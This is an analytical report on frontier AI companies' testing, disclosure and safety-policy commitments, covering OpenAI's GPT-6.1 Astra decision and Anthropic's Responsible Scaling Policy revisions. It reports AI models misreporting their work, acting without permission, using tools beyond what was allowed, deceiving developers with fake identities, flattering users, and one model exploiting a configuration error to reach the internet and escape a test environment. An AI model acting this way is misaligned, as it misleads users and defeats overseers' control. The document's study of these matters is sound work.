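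The Post did not say why OpenAI's leaders chose that date. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened on 14 May, the day after the release. The Journal also reported that a later analysis had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI maintained that the model had a "medium" risk rating, which permitted release. If the Journal's unnamed sources were right about the conference, competition set the deadline. The one-day gap alone would not show this, since a company can time an announcement to upstage a rival without shortening its testing.

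### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine new models. Testers had been able to spend six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the work and reported that the tests had become less thorough as well as shorter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the practice reckless.

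OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests faster, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can shorten tests that people used to run by hand, but it is less useful for finding abilities that nobody thought to test for. A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing.

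Former staff also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. This gives testers more time, and it can be reasonable if the two versions are similar and the test results leave a wide margin of safety. But the last stage of training may add an ability or a habit that the earlier version lacked. OpenAI said that the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it launched.

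The shorter testing times since GPT-4 are consistent with competitive pressure, but there are other possible explanations. When OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, it had few close rivals and had not yet launched ChatGPT. By 2025 it was competing with Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. It was also releasing models more often, so each was a smaller step from the last, and it had far more customers and investors to satisfy. Pressure from investors might have shortened testing even without competition.

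On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In an unusually detailed explanation, OpenAI wrote that some testers had felt that something was slightly off, but that it had released the update because the formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial had liked it. It promised that in future it would treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when other results were favourable. Nothing in the explanation suggests that a rival or a deadline forced the decision, and OpenAI could have put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts even without competition.

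### Safety documents that came after the models

For several models in 2024 and 2025, the company published the system card (Google and xAI call it a model card) late or decided not to write one.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | |
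| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) had the longest delay in the table. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4o scored no higher than "medium" in any risk category, but it published the evidence almost three months later. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 had no system card because it was not a frontier model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, explaining that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Within days of the launch, however, Google opened the model to anyone with a free account. The first card was six pages long, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller version on 28 April. In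 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The promise was voluntary, and nobody could penalise Google if it broke the promise.

xAI launched Grok 4 a day after an earlier version of its chatbot had praised Hitler in public posts. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company for releasing the model without a card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But the public could not see any results until August.

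Doshi also told TechCrunch that Google had sped up its releases to keep up with the industry. It is less clear whether competition also delayed the model card. Writing up finished tests takes only a little more time, so competition is a weak excuse for a delay of several weeks. Either the tests were unfinished at launch or publishing them was a low priority, and it is impossible to tell which from the dates alone. California has since required large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, which removes some of their discretion.

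### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI was again releasing models quickly. It launched its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna soon afterwards (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had decided not to release it.

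The Journal's article, Zeff (2026), *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, includes an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra performed poorly on alignment tests. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

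*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. The public therefore learned of it from a newspaper before hearing from the company, though Jain's interview shows that OpenAI had cooperated with the newspaper. Outsiders cannot test a model that is never released, so the evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from the company that built it, which had an interest in looking responsible.

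Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions are partly right. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. OpenAI therefore gave up one version but kept the most expensive part of the work.

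The decision had commercial drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual event for software developers. But OpenAI had launched a new flagship only weeks earlier, so it still had a recent product to sell. In the payoff table for two companies, a company that is cautious alone gets nothing, but OpenAI probably lost much less than the table implies. A company with an ageing product would have found the same choice harder.

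OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers who give an AI agent access to their files and accounts do not want it to lie about what it has done, so a careful company would fix such everyday faults even if it cared only about sales. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that customers loved but that carried a small risk of catastrophe.

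Politics may also have mattered. Beaumont reports that chief executives of AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI had also been calling for the industry to slow down. Jackson is unconvinced by the suspicion that the company wanted publicity, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The timing doesn't prove that this was a publicity stunt, just as GPT-4o's launch date doesn't prove that OpenAI took a shortcut.

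OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer, after the July escape from its test environment, whose victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for tighter safeguards: early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

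Tests of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had also raised safety concerns. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its findings on the same day as the Journal's report. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's previous models. It also created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. Still, a new model can be worse than a predecessor that was itself unsafe, so Jain's comparison does not establish how strict OpenAI's standard was.

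Jackson thinks that OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should make it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them, but none of these people work for the public. The government had intervened informally in June, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Jackson describes the September decision as apparently OpenAI's alone, and warns that its competitors might not behave the same way. Anthropic could take advantage of the delay, while Google, Meta and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, had strong reasons to catch up quickly.

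### What the release of GPT-6.2 Astra adds

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in its schedule lasted only weeks. The release does not show how the company arrived at a model it was willing to sell. OpenAI may have fixed the faults through further training, added safeguards around the model, changed its tests or accepted a lower standard. To find out, an outsider would need the results of GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tests, and a pass mark that OpenAI had set in advance. The episode also does not show what the company would do about a fault that took a year to repair.

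OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Under its 2024 rule, the company could release only models rated "medium" or below, and could continue developing only those rated "high" or below. The ratings have since changed meaning, so they can't be compared directly. The 2024 rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the later framework rates a model's capabilities and then requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The newer approach allows OpenAI to release a very capable model, and it makes the outcome depend heavily on the company's own judgement of its safeguards.

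OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now decides whether to release a model. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, and again before the public can. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), before a public release OpenAI runs further alignment tests, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools and reviews the alerts that the model triggered during internal use. It publishes the results in a system card. Outside testers also examine its most capable models.

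The post describes GPT-6.1 Astra as one of several models that OpenAI held back because they needed more time to meet its standards. According to EconoTimes, the company admitted that demanding stronger evidence slows releases, though it also gives OpenAI more confidence in going ahead. The post also says that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI made its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra during that pause, which may have made it harder to fix the model in time for October, although the company gave the test results as its reason for holding the model back.

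*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also written that its pauses in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. This is a direct statement about competition from a company affected by it. But it appeared in a proposal for rules that would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so the company had good reason to stress how much it loses by acting alone.

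OpenAI now has a policy for disclosing failures. Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The policy covers safeguard failures, whether or not they caused harm. It does not cover releases that OpenAI calls off because its tests found a problem, or launches that leave testers short of time. Competitors and the public would want to know about both.

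### How much companies disclose overall

Two indexes compare companies' openness more systematically. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model. These include the data and computing power used in training, the model's risks, and its effects after release. Companies can submit their own reports, and the researchers gather public information on those that do not.

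The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. The researchers also noticed that the big American developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little to gain from leading.

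The fall is partly due to changes in the index. The 2025 edition used revised, harder questions and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba that disclosed little. EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, argued in 2023 that the index rewarded paperwork about commercial products and undervalued the openness of research projects. The index is also hard to use for studying safety, because many of its points are for details of data and computing power, which could help rivals catch up. A company might keep these details secret for competitive reasons and still be frank about its safety tests, or it might disclose them and say little about its safety tests.

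The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on each company's policies and conduct, and a panel of outside experts grades each company from A to F. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
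|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D |
| Alibaba | – | – | D− |

Most of the grades improved over the year, while the transparency index fell. These results are compatible because the indexes measure different things, and only the safety index gives credit for good practice as well as disclosure. No company received better than a D in either 2025 edition for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than people.

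The grades are judgements by a small panel whose members and criteria changed between editions, so a shift of half a grade may mean little. The institute called for a pause in training powerful models in 2023 and for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, so a sceptic could reasonably expect its index to be severe. The experts rely largely on public documents and on what companies choose to tell them, which favours companies that write a lot about safety. A company could do well on both indexes and still give its testers only a week.

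## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was dropped

OpenAI has rarely said whether a rival's plans influenced its release dates. Anthropic was more open when, in February 2026, it withdrew a promise to stop developing models if it lacked the safeguards for them. It gave competition as a main reason. Every version of the policy is public, so outsiders can compare the wording before and after the change. But Anthropic said no rival had yet forced it to make this choice.

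### The 2023 commitment and its exception

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. In it, the company made if-then commitments to protect a model with stricter safeguards if the model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and expected to specify ASL-4 and beyond, which it left largely blank, as the technology developed.

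The promise to pause followed from this scheme. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety level. Scaling means training larger and more capable models.

The promise had an exception from the beginning, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent it. Under the policy's second version, of October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds,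 or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

Despite this exception, Anthropic continued to present the policy as a firm promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the original "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

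| Version | In force from | Main change relevant to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises to pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Widens the exception to cover rivals without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the threshold for AI that can do AI research into two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the list of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
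| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removes the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research |

Version 3.4 was still the newest on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

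Even before 2026, Anthropic sometimes adjusted a standard shortly before it had to meet it. It changed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic explained that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of users, so a few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference. The explanation is reasonable, but the timing shows how a company can keep an if-then promise without slowing down.

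### Two reasons for dropping it

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was the collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

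This reasoning makes marginal risk, the risk a company's model adds to what other companies' models already impose, more important than absolute risk. The argument is more convincing for some dangers than for others. If a rival already sells an unguarded model that helps people make weapons, a second such model adds little risk. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own AI, each company's model is a separate chance of disaster. Suppose six companies each run an independent 2% risk. The chance of at least one disaster is 11.4%. If one company withdraws, the chance falls to 9.6%, so its marginal risk is 1.8 percentage points, almost the full 2. Each company could call its own share small, even though the combined risk is large.

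The argument also assumes that rivals would act the same whether or not Anthropic paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a continuing race, a company that can see its competitor holding back sometimes has reason to do the same. A pause by Anthropic might have had that effect, or it might have sent customers to OpenAI, but Anthropic never tested which would happen. Anthropic also had a financial interest in concluding that the world is safer with it at the frontier, because being there brings in revenue.

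The second reason is that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which could mislead the public about the risk.

The temptation was greater because the thresholds were vague. Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

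On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The decision depended heavily on judgement, and Anthropic admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for such models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. The new policy then dropped the threshold. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome when it judged its own model, though nothing here shows that it reached its verdict to avoid the extra work.

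Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but this had mostly not happened. It also thought that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security capable of stopping the most powerful state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

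### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections. These include programs called classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, and security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. More demanding measures, such as security against state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

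To compensate, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades itself. It calls the goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. By April it had met two, which were to launch research projects on unusually strong security and to write an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is a modest achievement, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones. A later, more demanding goal was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, using a comparison it had chosen with reward programmes that ran from April to September.

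The other addition was the risk report, which covers the overall danger from Anthropic's models and the company's reasons for proceeding. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which accompanies a particular model, a risk report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using such a model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

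Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is one such document. It bases its assessment of the danger that a model might secretly act against its developers on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known faults is low. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. One section contains Claude's own review of the assessment.

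Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk others already impose. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own model adds little risk, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

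The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a risk report and then inform the board and the trust. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is a real check on the argument most open to abuse, but the executives write the report, so they have considerable influence over whether marginal risk's role counts as major. The founders and employees, acting together, can also override the trust.

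Outside review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also require outside review of any report, though it may be private. METR has reviewed parts of the August report.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the policy, Appendix A, sets out three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors.

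In the first, Anthropic is clearly in the lead. It has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic therefore promises to use its lead for safety, much as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model when it knows how far behind the others are.

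The second situation is a race among careful companies. This is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and to delay until it can.

The third applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has found a significantly better way to reduce one of the main risks, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but does not promise to delay while it does so.

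None of the three promises requires a delay in the situation that worried Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. They also don't clearly apply when Anthropic cannot tell what models its rivals have. Companies keep their strongest models secret for months, so evidence that nobody else is close will be hard to get. The first two promises are easier to trigger if competitors disclose more. This gives competitors some influence over Anthropic's conduct, since a rival that proves its own caution can oblige Anthropic to match it.

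Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but did not require it to. The company described the addition as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky (2026), who led the drafting of the rewritten policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

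Employees encouraged that impression. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Such assurances helped Anthropic recruit people worried about AI and made its critics look unreasonable.

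Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, accepts much of this. Thomas wrote that the company and its staff had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Thomas also revealed that staff had been able to read early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 since January 2025, four months before Anthropic issued version 2.2, which referred to a public commitment. The early discussion does not show that Anthropic had already decided to make the change, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved it only shortly before it was announced. But people relying on the promise had no way to know that it might be dropped.

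Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Mowshowitz thinks the change was larger than Kaplan suggests. The 2024 exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a rival was about to cross a threshold without protection, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross first. Mowshowitz credits the company for announcing the change before needing it, but thinks the change made future agreements harder because other companies and governments now have less reason to believe a laboratory's promises.

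Habryka similarly argues that the old policy was unworkable for a company trying to stay at the frontier, so Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should also face consequences for having made the promise. This seems fair. The text allowed Anthropic to change the policy, so critics who say the company violated it are wrong about its literal terms. But for more than two years Anthropic benefited from a stronger reading that its own staff defended, and it did little to correct that reading.

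Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They consider three options for Anthropic. The first was to keep the promise and pause, falling behind. The second was to keep the promise and use the exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The third, which they think was best, was to drop the promise and explain why. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought less had been lost than the headlines suggested.

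Critics also argue that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval for any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would have been much of a burden, they say, and the collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic didn't make them. They add that if only regulation can solve that problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for it. Karnofsky answered that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Critics replied that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public, and that Anthropic's leaders had often dismissed the idea of a pause. Amodei has since proposed legislation to slow frontier development but still opposes a general pause.

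### Whether disclosure can replace a limit

The old promise was not legally binding. The board could change it after consulting the trust, and no outsider could enforce it. It had force because breaking it would have embarrassed the company and prompted questions from staff, reporters and perhaps regulators. Williams and Freund note that a pause by a leading developer would also have been an unmistakable sign that it took the danger seriously, whereas a report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. Chris Painter of METR feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

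The first important test of the new approach came in November 2026. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and further acceleration is likely. In Anthropic's example, if the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows 9-fold in a year, at double the pace it would grow 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one.

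On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the text changed. Anthropic first warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later added that this had already happened. It then declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The system card for its newest model, dated the day before, stated that this model had probably not met it.

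This partly supports Anthropic's second reason for the rewrite. Once crossing the threshold no longer threatened to halt its work, the company declared the threshold crossed based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. But Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The news appeared in a prospectus, and investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them. Securities law may therefore have contributed more to this disclosure than the Responsible Scaling Policy did.

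Outsiders could not check the decision either. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts, saying they could help competitors. In the August risk report, it had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed low risk but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR could say so because it had seen the private version, whose figures implied a factor of 1.97, as Zinner reports. Readers of the public report could not tell how close the figure was to 2.

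The declaration could also activate the promises in Appendix A, which depend on whether Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic slowed down on 30 November even though it had dropped its promise to pause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A company can therefore pause without having promised to. The decision is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, in which Anthropic had told investors that it would not slow down on its own, and with its argument in February that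 a lone pause could make the world less safe. However, OpenAI had already paused some of its own training that autumn.

Mowshowitz wrote in April that a long pause that significantly set Anthropic back would prove the criticism wrong, and promised to say so publicly if it happened. A delay of a month or two does not yet meet that test, and Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes. Under the old policy, it would at least have had to show that the missing safeguards were in place, or change the policy in public. Disclosure can help stop a company only by informing people who have the power to stop it, and most readers of Anthropic's risk reports lack that power.

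### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made promises that depend on what its rivals do. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

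OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's 2024 exception, but it also requires OpenAI to remain better protected than the rival whose carelessness it cites, which Anthropic never promised. That condition is easy to meet if the rival has hardly any safeguards, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions had been met. There is no public sign that it has used the clause.

Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional in a more general way. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic drew a similar distinction a year later. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so its current terms may differ.

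In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. This promise worked in the opposite direction, calling for more restraint as a rival got closer to success. The Charter suggested that it might typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough. It has continued to compete with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has not publicly identified any project that meets the condition. A promise to help a competitor is especially hard to keep once a company has investors who expect it to win.

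### Evidence for a race to the top

Anthropic's leaders wanted the Responsible Scaling Policy to influence other companies as well as restrain their own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract talented people and competitors then adopt those practices to win them back. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up everyone else.

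The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for this claim. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic did, and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Anthropic says some developers also copied its use of classifiers to block help with biological weapons.

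However, governments were also pressing companies to adopt such policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks within a year, and several of the 11 did so only as that deadline approached. The evaluators who later formed METR had also been promoting such policies, and had helped Anthropic with the first version of its own. Anthropic probably made these policies easier to accept by showing that a company could adopt one and still grow quickly. But the dates are not enough to separate its influence from that of the governments, and there is little public evidence about recruitment, the mechanism Amodei emphasises.

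Other companies copied the practice of publishing a framework, which takes little effort, but limits that could stop a profitable model and lose a company revenue have not lasted. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI replaced its rule against releasing models rated above "medium". Thomas, defending Anthropic's rewrite, listed the limited uptake by other companies among the reasons the original approach had failed.

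Williams and Freund worried that other developers would treat Anthropic's retreat as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like its risk reports. OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is some reason for optimism. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and tightened its internal reviews, though only after serious incidents of its own. The record from 2024 and 2025 is less encouraging. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals' conduct in October 2024, Google DeepMind made its safeguards conditional in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause two months later. They may have arrived at these terms independently, but this sequence supports the view that companies copy each other's exceptions about as well as the earlier sequence supports the view that they copy each other's safeguards.

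## Models used inside companies before the public sees them

Outsiders could see that something had changed when OpenAI shelved a model or Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, but they see much less when a company starts using a new model internally. Before customers get the model, employees may have spent months using it to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. Even a careful decision about release comes too late to prevent any harm the model does during that time.

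Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The paper argued that governments and companies were neglecting the period when models are used internally before release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that tested parts of this argument.

### Why a company might keep its best model to itself

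Stix and colleagues expect internal deployment to grow because skilled researchers are AI companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do part of their job is worth a great deal. The leading company gains the most because it has the best model, and this extends its lead.

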